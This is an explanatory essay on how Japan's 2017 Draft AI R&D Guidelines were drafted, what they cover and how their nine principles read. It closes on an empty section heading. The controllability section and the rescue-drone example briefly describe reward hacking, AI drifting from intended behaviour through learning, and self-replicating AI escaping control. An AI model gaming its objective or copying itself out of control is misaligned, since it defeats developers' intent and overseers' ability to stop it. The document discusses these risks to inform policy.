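# Japan's 2017 Draft AI R&amp;D Guidelines and their influence on the OECD AI Principles

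## How the draft came to be written

The Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions ("the draft") are nine non-binding principles for people and organisations that research and develop AI. The Conference toward AI Network Society ("the Conference"), a panel of experts that advises Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, wrote the draft and released it on 28 July 2017. Although the principles concern developers, the Conference wrote the document for governments. It wanted the members of the G7 and the OECD to use the draft as a starting point for agreeing on their own guidelines. The Ministry announced the same day, in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017), that the draft was part of a longer report on the social, economic, ethical and legal issues of networked AI.

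The Ministry was formed in 2001, when Japan merged its posts and telecommunications ministry with two other bodies, and telecommunications remain one of its main responsibilities. The G7 is a forum where Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States coordinate policy with the European Union. The seven countries take turns chairing it, and Japan did so in 2016. The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an intergovernmental body in Paris whose members develop common policies, often as recommendations that carry political weight but are not legally binding.

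### AI networking and the Wisdom Network Society

The Ministry approached AI through its interest in communications networks. From early 2015, its research institute brought experts together to discuss what would happen as communications technology grew more intelligent. By 2016 they had identified one change as central, which they named AI networking. The Conference's Report 2017, which the Ministry circulated in near-final form as *報告書２０１７（案）* (2017), defines the term as AI systems connecting to the internet or other communications networks, and so forming networks with each other and with other kinds of system.

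The experts pictured this happening in four stages. In the first, an AI system works over the internet without cooperating with other AI systems, which was already common in 2017. In the second, several systems connect and coordinate. In the third, networks that include sensors and actuators (devices that turn a signal into physical motion) connect with human bodies and brains and extend what people can do. The Conference thought this stage might come before the second. In the fourth, people and AI networks coexist and cooperate in every part of social life.

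In a March 2017 speech, *開会の辞* ("Opening remarks"), Osamu Sudoh, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the Conference, explained why networked AI called for international governance. He said that an unconnected AI system has only local benefits and harms, while the effects of a connected system can cross borders immediately and grow as more systems join. He also argued that protecting users is a matter of social inclusion, because if providers of public and private services come to assume that everyone uses networked AI, people who cannot use it safely and at a fair price will be excluded from society.

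An earlier study group under Sudoh had tried the idea out on robots. It wrote twenty short risk scenarios, eight about technical failures and twelve about law and rights, and drew two lessons from them. People would soon need ways to handle local losses of control. Someone would also have to deal with chain reactions across the whole network, because a fault could spread through it to other AI systems.

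This reasoning suited a telecommunications ministry because it based the need for common guidance on the networking of AI systems rather than on their intelligence. The Cabinet Office ran its own panel on AI and society, and the science and industry ministries shared the national research programme with the Ministry, but the focus on networks gave the Ministry a subject of its own. That focus also set the draft's scope, as the Conference limited the principles to AI systems that can connect to a network.

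The draft's social aim is called the Wisdom Network Society. The study group placed it after the "information network society" and the "knowledge society" of earlier Japanese policy. By wisdom it meant the human ability to imagine how people and society should be, and to solve the problems that stand in the way, by applying intelligence to data, information and knowledge. In a Wisdom Network Society, people use AI networks to combine these abilities across distance. The fourth stage of AI networking describes a situation in which AI surrounds people and they can't do without it. The Wisdom Network Society adds the Conference's view that people in that situation should direct the AI network and stay at the centre of society.

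Eight basic ideas added detail to the picture, including benefits for everyone, human dignity and individual autonomy, innovative research with fair competition, and "controllability and transparency". Some, such as vigorous local communities, are close to slogans, while others reappear almost unchanged among the principles for developers.

### The eight principles at Takamatsu

The study group met from February to June 2016. According to the Ministry's briefing on its work, *ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議について* (2016), the group was to look ahead to the 2040s. It published its interim report on 15 April, two weeks before the G7's ministers for information and communication technology met in Takamatsu. In the report, the group listed eight principles for AI research and development and urged Japan to start work on an international version.

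The press expected strict rules. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported that the government wanted international rules that developers would have to follow, including a provision for stopping an AI program in an emergency. It also mentioned forecasts that AI would overtake the human brain by 2045 and a program's recent defeat of a top Go player.

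Sanae Takaichi, the minister, brought a milder text to Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April. Her one-page handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, contains eight principles, each with a one-line explanation: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Takaichi asked her colleagues to begin discussing an international guideline that developers would take into account, and the handout listed the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security as references.

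In Report 2017 the Conference wrote that the G7 had agreed to keep working towards AI development principles and a guideline explaining them, with help from the OECD and other international organisations. Tsuchiya (2018), in slides for a United Nations forum on the information society, likewise said that the participating countries had agreed to Takaichi's proposal. The evidence of an agreement from the meeting itself is weaker. In the body of their Joint Declaration, the G7 ministers (2016) named AI once, in a list of emerging technologies they wished to encourage, and promised to consider the wider social and economic effects of such technologies in their policies. They did not mention the eight principles. After the first day, the Japan Times reported Takaichi as saying that the other ministers had generally supported her call for further discussion.

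According to the Ministry's transcript of the closing *Joint Press Conference* (2016), Takaichi told reporters that the G7 should lead in developing AI principles, together with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The other heads of delegation did not mention AI in their opening remarks, which covered internet access, data flows and security. Ed Vaizey, the British minister, discussed it only when a Japanese reporter asked. He called Japan's approach "very sensible" and said that his government would like to help refine the principles. Japan therefore left Takamatsu with permission to continue and one minister's public interest in the content, but the eight principles remained a Japanese proposal.

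### The Conference and its OECD models

The study group published its final report on 20 June 2016 and put drafting research principles first on its list of future tasks. The Ministry then turned the group into a larger body with a wider remit, the Conference, which first met on 31 October. Sudoh stayed on as chair. The membership list, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議及び分科会構成員一覧*, includes professors of law, economics, education and computer science, the secretary-general of a group concerned with technology for older people, and the heads of NTT Data, NEC and Hitachi, so companies that the guidelines would affect were involved from the start.

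Two subcommittees did the detailed work. One, under Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, prepared the draft. The other, under Hideaki Shiroyama of the University of Tokyo, assessed how AI networking would affect society and the economy, partly to give the drafters concrete situations to consider. This second group examined ten areas of use, from farming to lending, and compared AI systems working alone with AI systems working together.

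In disaster relief, for example, a lone AI system might send a drone to look for survivors, with the risk that the connection fails or someone hacks it. Linked systems could coordinate rescue teams, vehicles and supplies, but they would create two risks that the lone drone does not. People who do not use AI may be given lower priority for rescue or left off the list, and a system that requests too much for its own users may disrupt the plan for everyone else.

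On 28 December 2016 the secretariat opened a public consultation, which ran until 31 January 2017. It did not yet have a draft, so it asked for views on a long list of open questions, which it set out for the Conference in *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017). The biggest proposed change was a ninth principle, collaboration, which concerned the ability of AI systems to connect and work with each other. The secretariat wanted it for balance, because most of the Takamatsu list dealt with risk. Hitoshi Mitomo, the Conference's deputy chair, had warned that too much stress on risk would leave an unhappy impression of a technology meant to make life better.

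The same paper explains what the Ministry took from the OECD. The secretariat compared three sets of OECD guidelines, on the privacy of personal data, the security of information systems and cryptography policy, and drew on them for the draft's layout and legal form. The security and cryptography guidelines have a short explanation directly under each principle, while the privacy guidelines have a separate memorandum. The secretariat preferred the first layout because a reader can take it in at a glance. If the OECD adopted the AI guidelines, the principles would go into an annex to a recommendation by its Council, the organisation's governing body, and requests to governments would go into the recommendation itself. The drafters were shaping their text to fit an OECD instrument more than half a year before they released it.

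The OECD texts were also suitable models because personal data, computer security and encryption all raise problems that cross borders over networks, as Sudoh said AI does. In each case, OECD members had agreed on a few general principles without a treaty. Fumio Shimpo, a law scholar at Keio University and a member of the Conference, pointed out that the OECD texts also rest on values such as the free flow of information and freedom of expression, and asked the drafters to state these in the AI guidelines as well.

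Companies, academics and members of the public replied to the consultation. Afterwards, the Conference made it explicit that it was writing shared guidance, not standards for developers to obey.

### The Tokyo forum and the other principles of the time

By the spring of 2017, others had also published recommendations and principles for AI. The White House had published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016, after four public workshops, with 23 recommendations to the federal government and others. A researcher from the Ministry presented the Japanese work in a closed session at the Seattle workshop. In December the IEEE, the international engineers' association, issued the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which is based on human rights, benefit to people and the natural environment, and the reduction of risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit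 organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the 23 Asilomar principles in February 2017. They range from research funding to the control of AI systems that improve themselves.

In Report 2017 the Conference summarised all three texts and acknowledged that it had used such foreign work in preparing the draft. But Takaichi had handed out the eight principles in April 2016, before any of these texts appeared, so the headings cannot have come from them. The texts influenced later decisions, such as how broadly to define AI.

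The Ministry invited many of the people behind these texts to a forum at the University of Tokyo on 13 and 14 March 2017. The forum's summary, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進フォーラム（国際シンポジウム）* (2017), records their views. Edward Felten, who had worked on the White House report, thought the technology was too young for new regulation of AI research, and preferred existing law and soft law, meaning shared guidance that is not legally binding. Greg Corrado of Google considered a single approach for every kind of AI system unrealistic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, urged people to take the loss of control over AI seriously. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft spoke by video link for the Partnership on AI, a body that large American technology companies had set up the previous autumn. Two senior OECD officials also took part, and one of them, Anne Carblanc, called for flexible guidelines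 that favour no particular technology.

The Conference saw broad agreement among participants that consensus should come through open, worldwide and continuing discussion, and that AI networking should serve a human-centred society, for which education matters. In its view, they also broadly agreed that soft law was the right approach and that developers must be accountable. The Conference also listed the concerns guidelines should cover: collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, privacy, security and fairness. Each of these except fairness became the heading of a principle.

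This consensus deserves some caution because the Ministry hosted the event and wrote the summary. Robert Bray, an official of the European Parliament, also spoke in favor of soft law, but a month earlier the Parliament had asked the European Commission to propose legislation on robots, including a register of smart robots and rules on liability for damage. Koichi Hori, an engineer who advised the drafting subcommittee, said at the close of one panel that there seemed to be little conflict at an abstract level and that the detailed work in each field was still to come.

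Support was easier to secure in Japan. On 30 May 2017 the Japanese cabinet added international discussion of AI networking at the G7 and the OECD to its national information technology plan. From 14 June to 7 July the Conference held a second public consultation, on a near-final Report 2017 that now had a complete draft of the guidelines attached. By then the Conference and its subcommittees had met fifteen times. The Conference made small changes in response to the consultation, such as fuller explanations, and released the finished text on 28 July, two months before the G7 ministers were due to meet again in Turin.

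## Whom and what the draft covered, and why it was not binding

In Report 2017, the Conference explained that the draft covered every developer because the guidelines would not be binding. It gave the same reason, among others, for not excluding kinds of AI that did not yet exist.

### What counted as AI

The drafters began without a definition of AI. In a discussion paper of 13 December 2016, the Ministry's secretariat suggested leaving the term undefined because researchers disagreed about its meaning and nobody could say how far the technology would develop. It proposed deciding the scope of each principle separately.

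After the first public consultation, the Conference defined "AI" in the draft to mean both AI software and AI systems. AI software is software that can change its own outputs or program through learning or similar processes, such as machine-learning software. An AI system is any system that has AI software as a component, such as a robot or a cloud service.

The Conference chose this test because a system that learns keeps changing while people use it, and may develop risks that its developer could hardly have foreseen or contained. Developers therefore need to take precautions that older information and communications technology did not require.

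Some members and respondents wanted the test to cover only AI with human-like autonomy, while others wanted it to cover only AI built for specific tasks, with no autonomy. A few members proposed the broader term "AI module", which would have included hardware or biological devices that do the same work as AI software. The Conference put off adopting the term because it had no settled meaning.

The draft covered only AI systems that can connect to a network, because the Conference was concerned with effects across borders. This limit excludes very little. The earlier study group had observed that most AI could technically be connected, even if it was not yet. The secretariat also wanted to include AI with a single narrow function, since linking it to other AI widens both its uses and its risks.

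The draft does not cover research in a closed space. The Conference's examples were a laboratory and a well-secured sandbox, an isolated computing environment where software can run without affecting anything outside. It justified the exception by citing academic freedom and the scale of the effects on society. The guidelines apply once developers work on a system connected to a network. The secretariat had suggested reminding developers to prepare during the closed stage, so that a system would meet the principles by the time they connected it or put it into service.

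### Developers and users

The draft defines a developer as anyone who does research and development on AI systems, including a provider that runs an online service on AI it built itself. Users include end users, whether people or organisations, and providers whose services run on someone else's AI. The roles are relative, so the same company can be a developer towards one party and a user towards another.

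The secretariat explained this with the example of a company that has built one AI, obtains a second from a vendor, and combines them into a single AI to run an online service. The company is a user in relation to the vendor, which is the developer of the second AI, but it is the developer of the combined AI in relation to its customers, who are the users.

The company counts as a developer in this case partly because the secretariat treated combining AIs, such as joining an image-recognition AI to a language-processing AI, as development. A provider that builds a service around other people's AI without doing any such development remains a user, even if its customers think of it as the maker.

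The distinction mattered because the draft's principles apply only to developers. AI that learns can change during use, as the Conference's definition assumes, so the Conference planned separate guidelines on the use of AI. Until those existed, the Conference offered no guidance specifically for providers that ran large services on another company's AI.

### The five basic philosophies

Between the draft's purpose and its definitions, the Conference set out five "basic philosophies" to guide the whole text:

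1. Achieve a human-centred society, in which everyone shares the benefits of networked AI and human dignity and individual autonomy are respected.
2. Share the guidelines, and good practice in following them, among stakeholders internationally.
3. Keep a proper balance between benefits and risks.
4. Ensure technological neutrality and lighten the burden on developers.
5. Review the guidelines constantly and revise them flexibly.

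The secretariat's December 2016 list also had five items, but two came from the description of the Wisdom Network Society, and none mentioned technological neutrality or the burden on developers. The drafters listed these concerns separately only after the first consultation.

Technological neutrality means that the guidelines should not hold back research because it uses a particular technology, such as deep learning, or a particular way of working, such as agile development, in which programmers build and revise software in short cycles. How developers apply a principle can therefore vary with the technology and its use. The Conference expected developers to follow each principle only as far as was possible or reasonable for their system.

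The draft is also restrained in scope and deals only with matters common to all fields. The Conference left it to the organisations working in a field such as medicine or transport, including international ones, to decide whether that field needed its own guidelines.

The fifth philosophy is close to advice that Toshiya Jitsuzumi, a member of the Conference, gave at its first meeting. He said that no one writing guidelines in 2016 could foresee the whole future of AI, so the drafters should set basic principles and leave some of the detail to later generations.

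### Soft law and the lost incentives

Under the draft, developers keep the principles in mind, work out what each one means for their own system, and explain to users and others what they have done. No authority checks the result. The Conference thought governments should be slow to create new regulation, including on fair competition and user protection, because the markets for AI were still forming. It expected technology and demand to keep changing, so it thought governments should watch these markets closely enough to act in time, without assuming they knew how the markets would develop.

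The secretariat had made a similar argument about cooperation between AI systems in a December 2016 paper. It called legal regulation premature while the technology was in its infancy, at least until harm became clearly likely. But it also proposed that governments consider several ways of rewarding developers who followed the voluntary principles. These proposals would have gone into the recommendation to governments that was to accompany the guidelines.

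One proposal was to attach conditions based on the principles to the AI that public bodies buy and the AI research they fund. Alongside it, the secretariat cited a White House recommendation that agencies review the terms of federal grants for AI used in important decisions about individuals. The review was meant to ensure that the products were sufficiently transparent and that there was evidence of their effectiveness and fairness.

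Another proposal relied on the market. Koichi Hori, the engineer who advised the drafting subcommittee, had argued that users should come to prefer AI that followed the guidelines, so that manufacturers would gain by following them. The secretariat turned this into a scheme with two linked parts:

- **Certification.** A developer would volunteer information about its AI. An independent body with the necessary expertise would then assess whether the AI met the principles and certify it.
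- **Relief from liability.** If certified AI harmed a third party, the law would reduce or remove the liability of a user who had relied on the certificate, for example by treating that user as not at fault. The service provider or the developer would take on a suitable share of the liability instead, with insurance behind it, so that the victim still had someone to claim from.

The scheme's two parts, certification and relief from liability, depended on each other. Relief from liability would make a certificate valuable to buyers, and their demand would give developers a reason to seek one. Developers could have stayed out, but the scheme would still have needed new liability law. The secretariat also suggested that insurers might vary premiums based on how well an AI met the principles.

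Under the draft, AI that did not meet the principles could still have been sold. The secretariat accepted this because it would encourage competition and because buyers also consider price and function. Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher on the drafting subcommittee, generally supported using markets but warned that people's choices could harm minorities or violate human rights. The secretariat therefore proposed that governments consider legislation in particular fields for matters, such as human rights, that nobody should trade off against other interests.

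None of these incentives remains in the main text of Report 2017. In its summary of what others should do, the Conference asked governments and international organisations to encourage dialogue, and governments to support AI research and the developer community. The closest remaining measure to certification was a request that standards bodies publish recommended models that fitted the guidelines.

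The Conference left parts of the December scheme for later study, including what information developers should volunteer to users, how to divide liability after an accident, and how insurance or a fund could help individuals and small firms that could not afford to pay damages. It no longer proposed to give anyone a legal or financial advantage for following the principles, and the main text does not explain why. The change fits the new concern with the burden on developers, but it left them with little reason to follow the guidelines beyond their own convictions and their reputation.

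### The dispute over general AI

The sharpest disagreement about scope was over artificial general intelligence (general AI), meaning AI that could handle a wide range of problems as a person can. The Conference mainly had in mind the task-specific AI of 2017, but its definition depends on learning, so it would also cover general AI that learned.

A minority of the Conference's members wanted to leave general AI out for the time being. They argued that there was little need to cover it, because it faced many technical obstacles and nobody could say when it would arrive, and that including it might restrict the freedom of research. A respondent to the June and July 2017 consultation made the same case in nearly the same words.

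Most members wanted to keep general AI within the definition because excluding it would depart from technological neutrality and require a clear line between task-specific and general AI, which many experts saw as points on a continuum. Progress was also fast and its direction uncertain, and general AI might carry wider risks than task-specific AI. The Conference thought that developers would not win public trust if the guidelines did not address people's fears about general AI. The guidelines were also not binding, and several other bodies had included general AI in their work.

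Experts disagreed about when general AI would arrive. The Conference cited the White House report, which described a consensus among private-sector experts that it was at least decades away. According to the same report, half of AI researchers put the chance of human-level general AI by 2040 at 50% or more. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit that models its research on the structure of the brain, expected general AI within ten to twenty years. The Cabinet Office's panel, by contrast, had limited its study to AI that already existed or was certain to exist soon.

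The Conference kept its definition but said in its replies to the comments that it had added a sentence calling for continued discussion of how to define AI as the technology developed. This was a small concession, but the minority's objection had also weakened somewhat since December. If public research grants had depended on the principles, a broad definition could have affected which projects received money. Without that condition, the draft could restrict research only indirectly, for example if funders or legislators later adopted its wording.

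### Researchers, universities and companies

Another respondent asked the Conference to separate researchers from developers and to exempt those working on advanced technology, perhaps with separate guidelines for them. The Conference replied that the two groups would be hard to tell apart, because research and development often happen together or blend into each other, and that the draft did not bind researchers in any case.

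One respondent worried that the exception for closed spaces was impractical, writing that a university laboratory could not realistically build an environment completely cut off from networks. The respondent wanted the guidelines to allow development on a network where only a very limited group, such as the participants in an experiment, would use the system. The Conference answered that the draft did not forbid or limit such work, and that researchers were only asked to keep the principles in mind. It added that a secure sandbox counts as closed even when the researchers are using a network, because the separation can be logical rather than physical. This makes the exception much easier to use than the secretariat's December 2016 version, which required a space with no connection to an outside network.

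The Conference took a similar approach when a respondent asked whether participants' consent would release researchers from the principles on privacy, user assistance and accountability. It offered no exemption, but said that researchers who explained an experiment properly and obtained consent would already be paying due regard to those principles, even if they gave participants less help or information than usual. Because the principles set no uniform standard, the Conference could interpret them generously enough to meet most requests for exemptions.

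Large technology companies had seats on the Conference. Japanese firms took part from the start, and the Ministry (2017) also listed the president of Microsoft Japan, Fujitsu's chairman and a public policy director from Google as members later that year. The companies may not have agreed with every part of the draft.

Preferred Networks (2018), a Japanese company that develops machine-learning technology, criticised the definition in an opinion dated 7 May 2018. The opinion was addressed to another body, a council preparing principles for a human-centred AI society. The company complained that people used "AI" to mean general AI, information systems of every kind, or systems based on statistical machine learning. It warned that applying arguments about one of these to another could mislead, causing society to lose benefits or overlook real risks.

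The company used the draft as its example of the second meaning. It pointed out that much ordinary software changes its output in response to data. For example, a Japanese text-entry program reorders the characters it suggests based on the user's earlier choices, and shopping sites adjust to each customer's tastes. The company argued that principles covering all such software should be called principles for information systems, without the word "AI".

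The criticism has merit. The Conference justified its definition by citing risks that developers can hardly foresee, but a text-entry program that remembers a user's choices poses few such risks. The Conference could answer that developers of simple software need to do only what is reasonable for that software. That would keep the burden small, but each developer would have to decide how much of the draft applied.

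## The nine principles and what they ask of developers

The Conference sorted its nine principles into three groups by purpose. The groups' English names come from Tsuchiya (2018), *Towards AI Network Society*. The list follows the English version of the principles in *AI R&D Guidelines*, an entry on the OECD's AI policy website about the draft.

To promote the benefits of AI systems:

1. Collaboration: pay attention to whether AI systems can connect to each other and work together.

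To mitigate their risks:

2. Transparency: pay attention to whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and obtain an explanation of its judgments.
3. Controllability: pay attention to whether people, or other AI they trust, can supervise a system and stop, disconnect or repair it.
4. Safety: take care that a system's moving parts and other devices do not injure anyone or damage property.
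5. Security: pay attention to the security of AI systems.
6. Privacy: take care that a system does not infringe the privacy of users or third parties.
7. Ethics: respect human dignity and individual autonomy in research and development.

To improve acceptance by users and other stakeholders:

8. User assistance: take care that a system supports its users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose.
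9. Accountability: make efforts to be accountable to users and other stakeholders.

Each principle has a commentary, and according to Report 2017, the commentaries share several requests. Developers should share information with each other, consult international standards where these exist, and assess and address risks throughout development. They should also tell users that a system may change as it learns, so that users can respond.

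### From "ensuring" to "paying attention"

The Draft AI R&D Guidelines changed the verbs in the eight principles that Takaichi had presented at Takamatsu in April 2016 and put a ninth, collaboration, ahead of them.

| Principle | April 2016 | July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | not on the list | "pay attention to" |
| Transparency, controllability, security | "ensuring" | "pay attention to" |
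| Safety, privacy, user assistance | "giving consideration so that" | "take it into consideration that" |
| Ethics | "respecting" | "should respect" |
| Accountability | "accomplishing" | "make efforts to fulfill" |

The Japanese verbs changed in the same way, so translation does not explain the difference. The wording softened most for transparency, controllability and security. A developer who only had to pay attention to controllability could lose control of the system and still have followed the principle, which would not be true if the developer had to ensure it. This fits the Conference's decision, after the first consultation, to write guidance instead of standards. The wording on ethics hardly changed, perhaps because a developer could already show respect without guaranteeing a result.

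Two changes affected the content. The 2016 handout called for control "by humans", but the 2017 principle does not say who should have control. The safety principle originally covered only people's lives and bodies, and the 2017 version also covers property.

### Collaboration

Under this principle, the Conference asks developers to follow international standards, use common data formats and open the interfaces through which programs exchange data. It also asks them to license certain patents on open and fair terms, including patents that anyone following a standard must use. The main purpose is to increase the benefits of AI networking, but the Conference also wants different developers' safety measures to work together.

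The secretariat had considered placing collaboration after the risk principles. In its December 2016 paper, it acknowledged that connecting systems is not a problem unique to AI, which was a reason not to put collaboration first. But people who cite a list tend to name its first few items, and if those were transparency, controllability and security, the guidelines would seem to be only about risk.

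The Conference expected old and new AI systems of very different quality to share the same networks, and it expected some of them to have competing goals. Common formats do not settle how such systems should negotiate or who should bear responsibility when their cooperation fails, and the Conference left both questions for later study.

### Transparency

The secretariat said transparency would help users trust AI and allow people to establish who was responsible after an accident. Hirano, who led the drafting subcommittee, added that manufacturers need to trace what a system did so they can make the next version safer.

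The transparency principle covers both verifying a system's inputs and outputs and explaining its judgments. Verification means checking what information the system received and what it did in response, which largely depends on keeping records. Explanation requires someone to be able to say why the system responded as it did. This is much harder with deep learning, because the software adjusts a very large number of internal values during training, and even its developers may be unable to follow its reasoning.

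The secretariat therefore proposed different levels of effort in December 2016. It said developers should make inputs, outputs and communications verifiable, and should try to make judgments verifiable and explainable as far as was technically and economically feasible. The secretariat had in mind AI that could endanger life or other important interests, or that people used to make major decisions about individuals.

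When the subcommittee discussed what this would mean in practice, Takahashi said developers of any type of AI could make available the source code, logs of the system's actions, communications and decisions, and the grounds for those decisions. He also warned that some types of AI might never be able to explain themselves. Kuze said nobody could guarantee transparency or controllability, but developers had to do something, and it mattered whether a person made the final decision.

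In Report 2017, the Conference noted that without explanations, for example, a local authority might be unable to answer a freedom of information request about a decision its AI had made, and a bank might be unable to justify a decision to a customer or an inspector. The Conference also listed verification and explanation techniques among the technologies it hoped researchers would develop. In 2017, developers could already follow much of the principle's guidance on records, but many would need better tools before they could provide explanations.

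### Controllability

The commentary on controllability starts before a system goes into use and continues while it operates. The steps are:

1. **Assess the risk beforehand.** The developer carries out verification, which the Conference describes as a check of formal consistency, and validation, a check that the system is sound in substance. A system can pass verification because it does exactly what its specification says, and then fail validation because the specification was wrong.
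2. **Supervise the system.** People, or other AI that they trust, monitor it and give warnings.
3. **Intervene.** If the system behaves dangerously, they stop it, disconnect it from the network or repair it.

If an AI system had a high or uncertain risk of escaping control, the secretariat also wanted developers to experiment with it in a closed space before release and to take precautions when moving it from the laboratory to the outside world.

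One respondent to the 2017 consultation thought the principle was about risk assessment and should be renamed accordingly. The Ministry replied that the commentary also covers supervision and intervention, and that developers should assess risks under other principles too, such as safety and security. The reply is convincing, since an assessment made before release cannot stop a system that later goes wrong.

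The replies also name three risks that the drafters considered. A footnote to the commentary covers the first two. One is reward hacking, in which an AI system formally meets its goal but defeats the developer's intention. Verification can miss this because the system does achieve the goal as written. The other is that a system changes through learning while people use it and starts to behave in ways the developer did not intend. The third risk is self-replication, in which AI copies itself and people lose control of it. The Ministry mentioned this risk in its reply to a respondent who wanted to forbid developers from giving AI the ability to copy itself. It said that the commentary took such risks into account, but it did not add a ban.

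The drafters took some of these ideas from research on the safety of advanced AI. The secretariat's December 2016 paper cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016) on reward hacking and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on testing AI in a closed space. It also listed risks closer to everyday engineering, namely that someone might use a system for a purpose its designer never considered, that a user might modify it badly, or that AI systems on the same network might disrupt each other.

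Supervision by other AI was partly a response to the problem of managing large numbers of AI systems. Kurihara, a member of the subcommittee, pointed out that a large group of simple AI systems can behave very differently from any one of its members, and suggested that using AI to check the systems might be the breakthrough. But people would then need a reason to trust the supervising AI, which might have faults of its own. In Report 2017, the Conference still included technology for supervising and controlling other AI among the technologies researchers needed to develop.

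Itakura, another member, warned that an emergency stop could also cause accidents and confusion, and asked for procedures for stopping a system and handing control to a person. The secretariat said the guidelines could include technical standards for emergency stops. It left open how people should supervise AI that improves itself or develops other AI.

### Safety, security and privacy

During the first consultation, a respondent objected that AI software cannot secure controllability, security or safety by itself, and that the guidelines might place too heavy a burden on its developers. The Conference answered that the principles applied to whole AI systems, not just to software. This makes particular sense for safety, because a robot's safety depends as much on its speed, weight and brakes as on its program.

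According to Report 2017, developers can make a machine safer by reducing the danger at its source, for example by limiting the energy with which a robot arm moves, or by adding a protective function such as automatic braking. Some systems may also have to choose whose safety comes first, as a self-driving car might in an unavoidable crash. In December 2016 the secretariat proposed that developers of such systems explain to users how and why they had designed the system to make that choice as it does.

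For the security principle, the secretariat started from the three standard aims of keeping information confidential, accurate and available. It added that a system should work as intended without outsiders taking it over, and should withstand physical attacks and accidents. It also asked developers to watch for weaknesses that arise through learning. When a respondent asked for a clearer account of the security risks, the Ministry gave as examples hacking and the use of AI for impersonation and other crimes.

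When another respondent asked how the draft defined privacy, the Ministry said it had deliberately left the term undefined because courts and scholars in Japan and abroad define it differently. Instead, the commentary specifies that the principle includes peace in one's private life, personal data and the secrecy of communications. Developers can use this list, but it does not define when an intrusion is serious enough to count as an infringement. The secretariat's December 2016 list also had a separate item for privacy of the body, which covers information such as brain data.

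### Ethics, fairness and weapons

Fairness has no principle of its own. In its December 2016 paper, the secretariat placed it under ethics, after a member named Kawashima suggested that developers should deal with prejudice in the data AI learns from. The secretariat proposed that developers take measures, as far as technically possible, to prevent such data from leading to discrimination based on race, sex or religion. The Conference met the same problem in its scenarios. In one, cameras in a shopping district might estimate people's age and sex to choose advertisements for them, and an AI system trained on biased data might choose discriminatory ones.

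The secretariat also wanted particular care with AI that connects to the human brain or body, and referred developers to existing debates in bioethics.

One respondent made the boldest request on ethics, asking that the guidelines say AI must remain a tool and nobody may arm it. The Ministry pointed to the draft's aim of a human-centred society. It said the commentary on ethics already took the debate on autonomous weapons into account by asking developers to consider international human rights law and humanitarian law (which governs armed conflict), and to see that AI does not unduly harm human values. This falls well short of the ban the respondent wanted. Humanitarian law restricts how armed forces fight but does not forbid weapons in general, so a company could develop an armed AI system and still claim to have respected the principle.

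### User assistance and accountability

The user assistance principle is mostly about how people operate an AI system. Developers should give users timely information for their decisions and easy-to-use controls. The commentary also recommends nudges, which present choices in ways that help people choose well without forcing them. The secretariat's examples include sensible default settings, clear options and warnings in an emergency. Nakanishi, a member of the subcommittee, wanted systems to alert people when something unusual happens, in a way that lets them take over.

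A respondent proposed renaming this principle the universal design principle, after the practice of designing products that everyone can use, including people with disabilities. The Ministry declined because universal design was only one part of the principle, which also covered information and choice.

Accountability is the only principle about developers' conduct rather than the properties of their systems. Report 2017 suggests information they might volunteer to users, such as a system's technical characteristics and the need to keep updating it. The secretariat also wanted developers to listen to the people their systems affect. If a service provider stood between the developer and the public, the developer could explain the system to the provider, who would inform the end users. Developers cannot give explanations they do not have, so accountability depends on transparency.

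### A rescue drone

The disaster scenario in Report 2017 includes a search drone that finds survivors with a camera and calls for help. This drone can show what the principles mean in practice. The Conference did not go through the nine principles for it, so the examples below are illustrative, except for points attributed to the Conference.

For collaboration, the developer could make sure the drone sends locations in a format the fire service's system can read. The Conference recommended common interfaces, or software that converts between different ones, for linking AI systems in a disaster. For transparency, the drone could record its images, route and messages, and show rescuers which part of an image made it report a person.

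Controllability would need the most work. The developer might verify that the drone always turns back when it loses its connection, and then validate this rule in a realistic exercise. The exercise could show that the rule is bad, because a drone that has just found someone would leave before it could report them. Reward hacking is also possible. If the developer trained the drone to make as many reports as possible, it might report the same survivor repeatedly. During the search, an operator would watch for such behaviour and intervene. The operator would have to land the drone to stop it, because switching the motors off in mid-air could injure someone below.

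For safety, the developer might give the drone a light frame and propeller guards, and for security, add a check that commands come from the rescue service. To protect privacy, the developer could have the drone delete pictures of homes where it finds nobody. Under ethics, and in line with the secretariat's proposal on bias, the developer could test whether the drone recognises children and people in wheelchairs as reliably as it recognises other people.

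Under the user assistance principle, the drone could display a confidence level and let rescuers choose between sending a team and taking a second look. The Conference recommended deciding in advance how much error to accept and which decisions to leave to AI. Under the accountability principle, the developer would explain those limits to the rescue service. The Conference also wanted the people involved to start talking to each other before a disaster.

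### When principles conflict

Some of these measures work against each other. If the drone deletes its pictures to protect privacy, investigators may not be able to find out why it missed someone. A drone that films inside damaged houses may save more lives, but it intrudes further on the people who live there.

The drafters knew of such conflicts. Hirano raised the tension between safety and privacy at the subcommittee's first meeting, and the secretariat noted that transparency could conflict with privacy, trade secrets and the secrecy of communications. Another member, Hagita, observed that a single cause could lead to violations of several principles, at once or one after another. For example, a hacker who took over the drone could use it to spy on people and could also crash it into them.

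In December 2016 the secretariat asked whether the guidelines should rank the principles or include a rule for settling conflicts between them. It thought this might be unnecessary if one of the basic philosophies was to balance the relevant values and interests. The third basic philosophy in Report 2017 is to balance benefits and risks, but this is little help when the conflict is between two risks, as with privacy and safety. The Conference's outline of the principles does not rank them.

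The principles set no uniform standard, so developers mostly have to weigh them against one another themselves. The secretariat had suggested that guidelines for a particular field could make exceptions where a principle did not fit. Without such guidelines for disaster relief, one company could keep all the pictures its drones take and another could delete them, and both could say they had followed the draft.

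## What came of the draft at the OECD and in Japan

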